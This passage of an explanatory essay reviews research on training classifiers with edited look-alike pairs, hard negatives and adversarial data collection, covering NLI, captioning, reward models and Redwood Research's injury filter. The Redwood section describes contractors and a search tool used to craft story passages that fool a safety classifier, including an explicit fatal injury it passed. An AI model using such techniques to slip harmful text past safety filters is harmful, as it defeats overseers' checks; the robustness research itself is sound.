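The table makes narrow edits look more consistently harmful than they are. In a further comparison by Joshi and He, using different samples of the data, training on word replacements or phrase replacements beat the average for ordinary samples on all six types. Training on insertions still did worse than that average on four of the six, including negation, where it scored 57.8% compared with 66.8% for ordinary samples.

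The harm also shrank when edited examples made up a small part of a larger set. With 7,000 training examples, 10% of them edited insertions, accuracy on negations was 77.3%, the same as with ordinary data, but the advantage on insertions fell to less than a percentage point. The *c*-*b*-*d* example behaves similarly. If a tenth of the clips are edited twins, the average of *y* × *d* is 0.8 instead of 0, so *d* keeps most of its weight. But the average of *y* × *b* is 0.64, compared with 0.8 without twins, so the classifier also keeps most of its dependence on the background.

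Results were more favourable on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, each about a short passage. RoBERTa learned nothing from pairs alone in the initial experiments, so Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with edited ones of a single type. They trained on three types and tested on five. Pairs beat ordinary data in 10 of the 12 combinations where the pairs lacked the tested type. For example, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only training on negations lowered accuracy, by between 2 and 3 points on word and phrase replacements.

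Some of this gain may come from learning the general style of edited questions rather than from transfer between decisive features. Edited questions make up half of every test set, and the classifier trained on ordinary data had none in its training set.

### Accuracy on separately collected text

Edited test sets are somewhat artificial, so a more practical test uses examples that other people wrote for other reasons. The inference pairs come from SNLI, whose sentences describe photographs. MNLI is a later collection for the same task, with premises from ten sources. In Joshi and He's experiment, RoBERTa got 70.0% of MNLI right after training on the pairs and 73.8% after training on ordinary SNLI examples. BERT did slightly better with the pairs, 60.2% against 59.7%. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better prior training can already pick up rare decisive features from ordinary examples,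 so it gains less from edits that point to a few of them.

Joshi and He tested the effect of more varied edits by keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, starting with insertions alone, and adding one type of edit at a time. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. With all the types included, training on the pairs worked better than training on the same amount of ordinary data.

That advantage disappeared above roughly 2,000 training examples, where the benefit of the pairs levelled off and ordinary data overtook them. Each new ordinary example can contain a decisive feature that the earlier ones lacked, whereas the workers seem to have kept making the same kinds of edit. On yes/no questions, additional pairs even lowered the score on a separate collection, perhaps because the classifier fit the edits it saw too closely.

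The edits also strengthened an existing spurious correlation. In ordinary SNLI data, a hypothesis with a word like "not" is usually a contradiction, and in the edited data this was true even more often. On MNLI examples that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on pairs. The lower accuracy came from the correlation the editors had strengthened, rather than from a decisive feature missing from the training pairs.

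### Why the published results disagree

In an early experiment on edited text, Kaushik and colleagues found that adding edited film reviews to the originals raised a small network's accuracy on other edited reviews from 55.7% to 92.0%. A network trained only on edited reviews did poorly on the originals, getting just 62.5% right. Teney and colleagues' later experiment also found a large gain on edited reviews from training on both kinds.

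These figures show that the network learned from the pairs to handle edits like those in the training data. Workers from the same pool edited the test reviews under the same instructions, so these reviews don't test whether the training carries over to differences absent from the training examples. The combined training set was also twice as large as either half.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, controlled for training set size. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 inference examples in Kaushik's paired data, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals from which the workers had made the pairs. On MNLI, the full paired set beat the 1,700 originals but did no better than the 8,300 ordinary examples, so adding edited examples was better than adding nothing, but new ordinary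 examples would have worked just as well here.

Whether training on pairs appears to help can depend on the baseline alone. In *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy rose from 67.9% with the small set of originals to 71.0% with pairs. Joshi and He found that accuracy fell from 73.8% with a larger ordinary set to 70.0% with pairs. The two paired results are only a point apart, so most of the disagreement comes from the baselines.

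Huang and colleagues also counted distinct four-word sequences. The paired data had 42,500, while the same number of ordinary examples had 60,200, because the two examples in a pair share most of their wording. One test added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. On this test, a classifier trained on the paired set, which adds thousands of edited examples to 1,700 originals, did worse than one trained on the originals alone.

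Counting examples may still be unfair to pairs if an edit costs less than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, compared the two at equal cost. They asked workers to reverse the answers to BoolQ questions by adding or removing up to four words, and built about 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals. Let an original cost 1 unit and an edited version cost *r*. With *k* questions in each group, including the original, a budget of *B* buys

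*B* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

groups. With a budget of 1,500, groups of four and *r* = 1/3, each group costs 2 units. The money buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions, instead of 1,500 unrelated ones.

When edits cost as much as new questions, group size made no difference on two of the three test sets. When edits cost 60% as much, Khashabi and colleagues report gains of 9% on questions that experts had edited and 4.5% on questions from another collection. They estimate that their own edits cost a third as much as new questions, which would give gains of about 10% and 5%, but this estimate relies on a guess that writing a new question costs $0.60. For inference data, Joshi and He cite evidence that editing an example costs about as much as writing one, which would remove the advantage.

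Language models can now write edits for very little money, which favours pairs in any comparison at equal cost. Khashabi and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which edits are free and only originals are limited. Accuracy generally rose with each edit added to a group, up to the maximum of three. They expect the gains to end once the edits become too similar. Adding cheap edits also doesn't help with features that none of the edits change.

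How well training carries over also depends on the task. Reviewers express their opinions largely through words of praise and blame. The workers often edited these words, which are also decisive in reviews of restaurants or kitchen appliances. Inference depends on actions, numbers, places and how the parts of a sentence fit together, so a given set of edits covers less of it. In the equal-size comparison by Qiu and colleagues, adding twins in the simplest way improved BERT by 0.9 points on other sentiment collections and by only 0.3 on inference.

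### Sexism and hate speech

Abuse detection is closer to the high-stakes uses of look-alikes, and here the pairs had the clearest benefit but also a clear drawback. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on datasets of equal size, with and without edited examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

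| Task | Same source: ordinary | Same source: with pairs | Other source: ordinary | Other source: with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In every row, the pairs lowered the score on text from the training source and raised it on text from other sources. The linear model predicts this result if the pairs remove a shortcut that works only at the training source. The gain on sexism is large, but 0.66 is still a poor score for a system that might remove people's posts.

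Sen and colleagues distinguish direct edits, which change words about the label's main subject, such as a gender word in a sexist message, from general edits, such as adding a negation. About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. One turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". Training on direct edits generally worked better than on general ones, especially for sexism.

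But the commentary example also shows how direct edits can teach a classifier the wrong rule. Whether a message is sexist depends both on whom it concerns and on what it claims about them. This pair changes the target but keeps the hostile claim, so a classifier can get both sentences right by flagging any mention of women. It might then also flag "Females commentate on sport".

In a follow-up test, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, ran classifiers on harmless messages that mention gender or identity. Classifiers trained on pairs had higher false-positive rates than those trained on the original data. The rates were highest with direct edits, even though these had raised the average score on new data. Mixing direct and general edits reduced the problem. A platform choosing by macro-F1 alone would therefore have picked the classifier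 more likely to flag women for mentioning their gender.

### Attempts to widen what the pairs teach

One remedy is to get more from the original examples, where decisive features that the edits left unchanged still go with the label. Fan and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. The first favours a classifier that works well on the original data and the edited data separately. The second penalises differences between twins in the part of their representations that has no effect on the predicted label. Together, the penalties raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7% and BERT's from 63.5% to 64.7%. BERT's accuracy on sentiment data from three other sources rose from 89.0% to 90.1%. These gains are small, and the penalties can't recover a decisive feature that is also missing from the originals.

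On most sentiment tests from other sources, the looser, machine-written rewrites of Howard and colleagues gave better results than crowdworkers' minimal edits, but the crowdworkers' edits gave higher accuracy on tests that people had edited. Each method did well on text that resembled its own examples, so an edited test set can favour one kind of training data over another.

There is less evidence about large language models used as classifiers. Román Jaimes (2025) used a language model to write the pairs, but the classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a compact network. The share of pairs with both members labelled correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. The 468 test pairs were generated the same way as the training pairs and targeted the same sort of suspicious phrases, so the result provides little evidence about differences absent from the training pairs. Zangooei and colleagues (2026) used a model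 with 8 billion parameters, and the gains they reported were on the six criteria that its training covered.

The limit may therefore persist in large models, but these experiments don't settle it. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa suggests two opposing effects. A stronger model may be protected because it already responds to the feature that the edits miss. But it also has less to gain from the edits, so any damage is more likely to outweigh the benefit. Someone could test this by repeating the six-type experiment on a current model, leaving out one kind of edit at a time.

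### Photographs and their reconstructions

Detectors of machine-made images can train on much closer pairs than editors can write. Many image generators produce a compressed version of a picture, which a network called a decoder then turns into pixels. A developer can compress a real photograph and run it through the same decoder. The result looks almost identical to the photograph but carries the decoder's faint traces. The developer then labels the photograph "real" and the reconstruction "machine-made".

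Pairing each photograph with its reconstruction rules out many shortcuts because both images show the same scene. If the real images in an ordinary training set show holiday scenes and the generated ones show fantasy castles, a detector can succeed by recognising castles. The developer still has to save both images in the same file format with the same compression, or the detector can use those differences to tell them apart.

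In the linear model, the decoder's traces are the edited feature. A detector trained on such pairs should do well on new generators whose decoders leave similar traces, even if none of their images were in its training data. There is no reason to expect it to do well on a generator that works directly on pixels and leaves different traces. The detector may also learn to ignore garbled lettering and hands with six fingers, which are useful signs of a generated image. A reconstruction copies the photograph's lettering and hands, so they are the same in both members of a pair and correspond to *d*. Reconstructing each photograph with several decoders would cover more kinds of trace, and adding some fully generated images would give the detector examples of the visible mistakes.

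### Testing the coverage explanation

Most of the results on edited text are consistent with the idea that training on pairs transfers when the pairs cover the features that decide the label at test time. If this is right, adding new types of edit should help even when the number of examples stays the same, and it did on MNLI. More pairs of the same types should eventually stop helping, and they did stop helping above 2,000 examples. A large share of ordinary examples should preserve performance on features that the edits leave unchanged, and the loss on negations disappeared in the set of 7,000.

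The results on BoolQ fit this explanation less well, because pairs usually helped with types of edit that they did not contain. One reasonable reply is that an edit's type describes how the words changed, not which fact decided the answer. Replacing "swimming" with "running" and inserting "not" before "swimming" are different types of edit, yet both change what the person is doing. But this reply makes the explanation hard to refute, because we would be inferring whether the features overlapped from whether training transferred.

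The worse performance on negation has a different cause, at least in part. The edited data contained negations, but too many of them were in examples labeled as contradictions, so the word "not" became an even stronger clue to that label.

Huang and colleagues' word counts suggest that pairs may instead fall behind ordinary data simply because their language is less varied. Joshi and He's experiment, which increased the number of edit types, can't rule this out, because new types of edit probably also add new wording.

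To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to name the decisive features before training. For an inference task, annotators could mark whether each training pair and test example depends on the person, the action, the place or the number. The researchers would then build training sets of equal size and equally varied wording, each lacking pairs for one feature. If coverage explains the results, a classifier trained without number pairs should lose accuracy mainly on examples that depend on numbers. If accuracy stays the same, or falls by a similar amount on all examples, the coverage explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

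## Models that treat every small change as decisive

Pairs that never vary a decisive feature can teach a classifier to ignore it, but pairs can also make a classifier react to changes that don't matter. If every edit in the training data changes the label, a model can learn that edited inputs get a different label without learning which edits matter.

### Four clips that permit the wrong rule

Suppose a developer has two clips of one person shoving another, and digitally alters each one so that the hands stop short of the other person's coat. The software leaves a slight blur wherever it changes the picture.

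| Clip | Does the shove land? | Edited? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Violent |
| 2, made from clip 1 | No | Yes | Harmless |
| 3 | Yes | No | Violent |
| 4, made from clip 3 | No | Yes | Harmless |

The rule "violent if the shove lands" labels all four clips correctly, but so does "violent if nobody edited the clip". In the logistic classifier from earlier, let *c* be +1 if the shove lands and −1 if it doesn't, and let *e* be +1 if the clip was edited and −1 if it wasn't. For every clip, *y* × *c* is 1 and *y* × *e* is −1, so the first update changes the weight on *c* by 0.5 and the weight on *e* by −0.5. The two weights stay equal in size and opposite in sign throughout training. If someone recolours the coat in a clip of a real shove, both features are +1, so the score is 0 and the classifier gives "violent" a probability of 0.5.

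If we replace clip 4 with a recoloured copy of clip 3, which is still violent, the two form a same-label pair and the editing rule gets clip 4 wrong. The first update for *e* shrinks to −0.25 while the update for *c* stays at 0.5, so a recoloured assault scores 0.25, which is correct. With more training, the weight of *c* keeps growing and the weight of *e* levels off near −0.55. A large network might memorise a single exception like this, so in practice it would need many such pairs.

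Editing examples in both directions also makes the rule fail, as it did with Kaushik's film reviews. Image captions are usually less balanced, because the original caption fits its image and the altered captions don't.

### Captions that no longer fit

CLIP is a widely used model that scores how well a caption fits an image, but it often misses small differences in wording. For one photograph of brown grass, it scored "brown grass" 0.236 and "blue grass" 0.240. Several research groups tried to fix this by fine-tuning CLIP (training it further) with altered captions as hard negatives.

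Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, checked whether the fine-tuned models could tell edits that change the meaning from edits that don't. Their test has 56,191 examples, each with an image and three captions: the original, a wrong one from an existing benchmark, and a new one that still fits. They used two kinds of edit:

- A replacement changes one word or phrase. "Cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board far from pan", which is wrong, and "cutting board near pan", which still fits. The researchers wrote the harmless substitutes by hand, for 14 relations and 24 attributes.
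- A swap exchanges two parts of the caption. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door", which is wrong, and "the open door and the crouched cat", which still fits.

To pass the usual test, a model only has to score the original caption above the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. In the stricter test, the original and a second correct caption must both outscore the wrong one, so guessing gives 33.3%. Brittleness is the share of examples in which the wrong caption ranks between the two correct ones. On a sample of 200 examples, people scored 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps.

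The table shows CLIP and five of the seven fine-tuned models, with the kind of wrong caption each one trained on. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Replacements: usual | Replacements: stricter | Replacements: brittleness | Swaps: usual | Swaps: stricter | Swaps: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP (swaps) | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
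| CREPE-Swap (swaps) | 63.5 | 50.4 | 19.8 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 26.0 |
| CREPE-Replace (replacements) | 73.7 | 53.9 | 23.9 | 71.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| SVLC (replacements) | 76.6 | 44.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM (replacements) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |

DAC-LLM scores very well on the usual replacement test, but it also ranked the synonym correctly in only 56% of the examples it got right, compared with 76% for CLIP. On the photograph of grass, one fine-tuned model gave "brown grass" a score of 0.152, "blue grass" 0.143 and "chestnut grass" 0.134. It had learned to reject the wrong colour, but it scored the synonym even lower.

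The errors also go in the direction an "edited means wrong" rule would produce. The gap between the usual and stricter scores is the share of examples in which the model ranks the original first and the synonym last. These examples account for 38.7 of DAC-LLM's 40.1 points of brittleness and 14.9 of CLIP's 23.2.

The decrease of up to 38.7% that Kamath and colleagues highlight is that same gap. It compares one model's results on two tests, not its results before and after fine-tuning. On the stricter replacement test, DAC-LLM still beat CLIP by 2.1 points, compared with 26 points on the usual test, while SVLC scored 2.3 points below CLIP. On swaps, all five models in the table kept most of their gains.

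Unfamiliar wording may explain part of the drop on replacements. The harmless substitutes include "ivory toilet" and "ingesting woman", and a model could score these low because they are odd. On swaps, which reuse the words of the original caption, the fine-tuned models' brittleness was at most 4.7 points above CLIP's, compared with 16.9 points for replacements. But the two explanations overlap, because many of the wrong captions are odd too ("woman helping fork"), and a model could learn to detect editing by detecting odd phrases.

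### Whether the failure spreads to other edits

Kamath and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that training on wrong captions alone teaches a model to detect edits of any kind, so that oversensitivity transfers between swaps and replacements. The five models fine-tuned on replacements averaged 23.2% brittleness on swaps, only slightly above CLIP's 21.7%, and two of the five were below CLIP. The two models fine-tuned on swaps averaged 20.7% on replacements, better than CLIP's 23.2%. The damage was clearest on the kind of edit a model had trained on.

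### Adding captions that still fit

If models treat every small change as decisive because they were trained only on edits that matter, adding harmless edits should help. One version of SVLC was also trained on paraphrases of each caption. Compared with the version without paraphrases, its brittleness fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements but rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps, and its score on the stricter swap test was 16 points lower. Kamath and colleagues write that the paraphrases significantly increased oversensitivity, which doesn't match the replacement result. A free paraphrase differs from the original in many ways at once, so training on it can't teach a model that a particular small edit is harmless.

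Kamath and colleagues therefore had a language model, Llama 2, make small, harmless edits to captions from COCO, a standard image collection. They fine-tuned CLIP on 591,753 COCO captions, each accompanied by one altered caption that still fit the image and one that didn't. They also trained versions that left out one type of altered caption or the other.

| Altered captions in training | Replacements: usual | Replacements: stricter | Replacements: brittleness | Swaps: usual | Swaps: stricter | Swaps: brittleness |
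|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Fitting only | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 25.0 |
| Both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

Training on both gave the best scores on the stricter test, but the gains over training on wrong captions alone were modest, at 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 for swaps. The score on the usual replacement test fell by 4.9 points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have rejected the better model.

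Nearly all the gain on replacements came from attributes such as colours, where the stricter score rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. For relations such as "next to", it fell from 52.6% to 51.9%. A lack of relation examples doesn't seem to explain this alone. Llama 2 had mostly replaced objects and attributes, but when the researchers generated more edits aimed at relations and trained again, the results hardly changed.

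Kamath and colleagues also trained a model on both kinds of caption using only replacements. Its brittleness on swaps was 26.5%, no better than that of the model trained on wrong captions alone. A developer who wants a model to ignore several kinds of harmless change probably has to include each kind in training.

### Ignoring every small change

A model trained only on harmless edits can learn to ignore all edits. The version of CLIP trained only on fitting captions scored 58.5% on the usual replacement test, compared with 61.6% for the original CLIP. Tramèr and colleagues found a more severe form of this problem in classifiers designed to ignore every change below a certain size.

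In one of their examples, they replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The distance between the two images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, was 19. Random noise spread across the whole photograph can change it by the same distance without anyone noticing. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image within that distance ignores the noise but also calls the pineapple a goldfinch. If the distance is reduced enough to exclude the pineapple, the classifier is no longer guaranteed to ignore the noise.

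Tramèr and colleagues tested classifiers on digits altered, like the 3 that became a 5, so that people read them as a different digit. An ordinary classifier matched people's new reading in 80% of cases, while three classifiers built to withstand changes of this size matched it in 38% to 58%. Agreement with people kept falling as the researchers trained classifiers to resist larger changes, and even training to resist very small changes lowered it compared with no such training.

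Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the standard digit collection contains tidy, centred digits and few of the images in between. A classifier can therefore rely on features that are stable and predictive in the collection but don't define the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels in that collection is a fairly good sign of an 8.

The researchers recovered some of the lost agreement by also rotating and shifting the training images slightly, which is known not to change the digit. Classifiers trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier. Same-label pairs avoid the basic mistake if people choose them by what changed rather than by how much.

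### Tied answers in reward models

Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. In the comparisons that reward models learn from, the better answer is often longer or more neatly formatted, so a reward model can learn to reward length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that adds pairs of answers, some with differences that should change the score and some with differences that shouldn't.

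For the first kind of pair, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model has to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the program attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer helps with that question, so the correct label is a tie, even though the answers still differ in length and style, and nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. The program then keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or has low confidence.

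Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). If the first answer is better, the loss is −log σ(Δ), which falls as Δ grows. For a tie, it is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when Δ is 2 or −2.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. On safety questions, Crome scored 87.1% and RRM 74.7%. Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's in all six combinations of base model and reward model type, but it scored lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six and on difficult chat in three.

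On reWordBench, which rewrites RewardBench's test items without changing their meaning, the Gemma-2-9B version of Crome was the most accurate model on 21 of 23 kinds of rewriting. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, while RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of Crome's lead on rewritten items therefore comes from being more accurate in general rather than from being less affected by the rewriting.

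Every version trained with neutral pairs, or ties, had a higher average on both tests than a version trained without them. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best version used ties in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one.

This difference plausibly arises because a reward model could learn to give all off-topic answers the same score and still prefer the longer of two on-topic answers. A tie between two on-topic answers penalises that preference directly. However, the tie depends on the rewrite being as good as the answer it should match, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that rewriting can accidentally change the quality.

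### Tests from 2026

Recent tests find that models, including those never fine-tuned on wrong captions, still react to changes that people consider harmless. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that adding text over an image changed the answer of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, in about 19% of cases. According to *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026), a subtle shift in exposure can change the final answers of even the most advanced models.

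*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested five programs that score captions. Moving the main object from the top left of the image to the bottom right shifted the scores by about 7–9%. In 96.6% of 480 sample pairs, most annotators judged the two versions equally good. Turning the image upside down raised the scores by 6–8%. A rule that treats any edit as wrong would have lowered them, so opposite-label pairs are only one source of oversensitivity.

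A model can become less sensitive to harmless changes without becoming less sensitive to real ones. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Switching off one internal feature reduced the share of answers that changed when the question was reworded, from 15.6% to 10.8%. Sensitivity to swaps, which the paper uses as a sign that the model responds to the image, rose slightly from 30.8% to 32.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

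*Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) compares how much a model's output shifts when someone hides the evidence, such as part of a chart, with how much it shifts when someone rewords the question or restyles the chart. Random interventions in training made the model more sensitive to both kinds of change. The paper's own method made it more sensitive to hidden evidence but less sensitive to rewording and restyling.

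A test can also expose the "edited means wrong" rule without using synonyms. Each item in *CompoSET* (2026) has an original image and caption and an edited image and caption. The edited caption is correct for the edited image, so a model that always picks the original caption fails. But a model that rejects every synonym could still pass, because the test compares only those two captions.

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue that gains from hard negatives often fail to carry over to wrong captions with a slightly different structure, and they train without hard negatives. They fine-tune a model to match images with short phrases from the real captions, such as "a red couch". Many images contain a couch and something red, so the model has to connect the colour to the object. They report the best results to date on SugarCrepe++, a test that, like Kamath's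 stricter one, requires two correct captions to outscore a wrong one. They also report a modest loss on ordinary image classification.

For video, *ViTAL-X* (2026) pairs the correct caption of a clip with one that gets the events wrong, for example by reversing their order. People chose the correct caption 85.1% of the time. As with the older image tests, a model could score well on such pairs and still reject a harmless rewording. A stricter test would use two correct captions and require both to outscore the wrong one. For the clip of the shove, the correct captions could be "he shoves the man, who then falls" and "the man falls after he shoves him", and the wrong one "the man falls, and then he shoves him".

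## Repeated search for a classifier's mistakes

People who write pairs before training have to guess which differences a classifier will miss. Developers can also train the classifier first and then look for its mistakes. People or programs search for inputs it gets wrong, other people label the inputs they find, and the developers retrain the classifier on those examples and repeat the search. Researchers call this loop adversarial training, or adversarial data collection when people write the examples. Hard negative mining also works in rounds, but it finds only mistakes in an existing pool of data, whereas these searchers can create new inputs.

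The examples therefore follow the classifier's current boundary. In the earlier example, the classifier trained on twins with only *c* flipped gave no weight to *d*, the timing of the fall, so it could only guess when the hands were hidden. A searcher who can see the scores would soon notice this and submit a batch of clips with hidden hands. In these clips *c* is 0 and *d* equals *y*, so the next update to the weight on *d*, averaged over the batch, is 0.5. The classifier then starts to use the timing, so the searcher has to find another weakness.

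As with other methods, the batch needs examples with both labels. Searchers usually look for one kind of error, such as missed assaults. If they submitted only assaults, the classifier would wrongly learn to treat hidden hands as a sign of violence.

### Three rounds on offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) repeatedly searched for mistakes in a classifier for offensive messages and retrained it. They had first trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier did not flag. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each. They averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 after one round of retraining and 1.6 after two.

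The researchers then retrained the classifier once more and asked workers to continue a conversation with an offensive reply. The workers' average rose to 2.89. In one conversation, a speaker says that he likes reading more than cooking, and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply is rude only in context. The classifier had learned from single messages, so three rounds had made it harder to fool with those, but it could still be fooled by replies like this one. Retraining on conversations helped most when the network's input included the earlier messages and distinguished them from the reply.

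After three rounds of the loop, the classifier also raised more false alarms on ordinary data. It missed 13.9% of offensive Wikipedia comments, down from 18.5%, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%. Together, these figures imply about 2.5 times as many false alarms. Part of the change may come from the threshold, which Dinan and colleagues adjusted on the newly collected messages.

### The injury classifier

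Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to take this repeated search much further. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a filter that would almost never miss an injury to a character in a story. A language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The classifier, a network with 304 million parameters, has to reject the new sentence if it introduces a physical injury to any character. If the classifier rejects the sentence, the language model keeps writing new ones until one is accepted.

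The first version of the classifier trained only on passages from the stories, each with a machine-written continuation. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand. They could see the classifier's score as they worked, and could submit a passage if they thought it contained an injury and the classifier put the probability of one below 5%.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the passages from the first round. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
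3. Contractors rewrote passages with a search tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements.

Contractors then labelled everything.

| Training data | Examples | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Round 1, written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Round 2, paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Round 3, rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

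Many of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes. About four in five paraphrases contained no injury, either because GPT-3 had removed it or because the original had none. Labelling the paraphrases correctly kept the classifier from learning to reject thousands of harmless passages, and meant those passages could serve as look-alikes.

To make the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing one original example for each new one. By the end, the attack data made up about 11% of the set. They then timed how long contractors needed to find a new mistake. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

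| Search method | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Finding a mistake took contractors about twice as long after training, with or without the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled earlier versions nearly as often, which suggests that retraining had introduced few new faults. But a contractor with the tool could still fool the final classifier in under half an hour.

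The attack data made no measurable difference on 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 of them with an injury. The first classifier missed 2 injuries, and the versions after the three rounds missed 3, 2 and 2. Because the first classifier missed so few, this test could have shown only a very small improvement.

A very low threshold explains most of this reliability. All four versions rejected any passage they gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury, so they also rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of harmless passages. This did little harm to the quality of the text. When raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Wrong rejections would do more harm on a video platform, which can't replace a harmless video the way a language model can write another sentence.

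### The team's second look

Redwood's researchers later decided that their first description of these results was too positive. They had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but the attack data had not even reduced the rate of random failures. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the team had made some gains against the attacks it trained on but probably little progress against others.

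The classifier also still made glaring mistakes. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the search tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a character suffers an explicit, immediately fatal injury. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, so it would have passed the filter.

Contractors had rarely submitted passages in which the injury was so obvious. A typical example hinted that somebody had been hurt the day before. The instructions encouraged this, because the goal was to get the lowest possible score on a passage that still counted as injurious, and the easiest way to lower the score is to make the injury less obvious. In the original paper, the worst mistakes found in later classifiers seemed milder than those in earlier ones, but that result came from one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. It may also reflect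 what the contractors chose to write more than what the classifier would let through.

The researchers also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the attack data. Contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Passages produced this way may share an unusual style, which the classifier can wrongly treat as a sign of injury. More frequent updates would have made the old tactics fail sooner and forced the contractors to try others.

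The method may still work. The team said poor training choices could explain the result, and one follow-up check supports this. With the threshold at 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of the rewritten passages in the validation set harmless, although about two thirds contained an injury. It had barely learned from such examples, so the longer search times must reflect fairly small changes in score around a very low threshold.

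### Do borderline examples protect against glaring failures?

A classifier that catches a hint of an injury can still miss an explicit one, because the score depends on more than how explicit the injury is. Something else in the passage can lower the score.

Suppose a classifier gives each sentence the score

6*i* − 8*w* − 2,

where *i* runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for an explicit one, and *w* is 1 if the surrounding wording is of a kind that the classifier associates with harmless text, and 0 otherwise. It rejects sentences with positive scores. An explicit injury in ordinary wording scores 4, so the classifier catches it. A hint of an injury, with *i* = 0.2 and *w* = 0, scores −0.8 and gets through. An explicit injury in the misleading wording scores −4 and also gets through.

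If we now train on hints alone, using the same update rule as before, the weight of *w* stays the same and the weight of *i* rises by only 0.2 for every 1 that the constant rises. After one such change, the score is 6.2*i* − 8*w* − 1.

| Sentence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Hint of an injury, ordinary wording | −0.8 | 0.24 |
| Explicit injury, misleading wording | −4 | −2.8 |
| No injury, ordinary wording | −2 | −1 |

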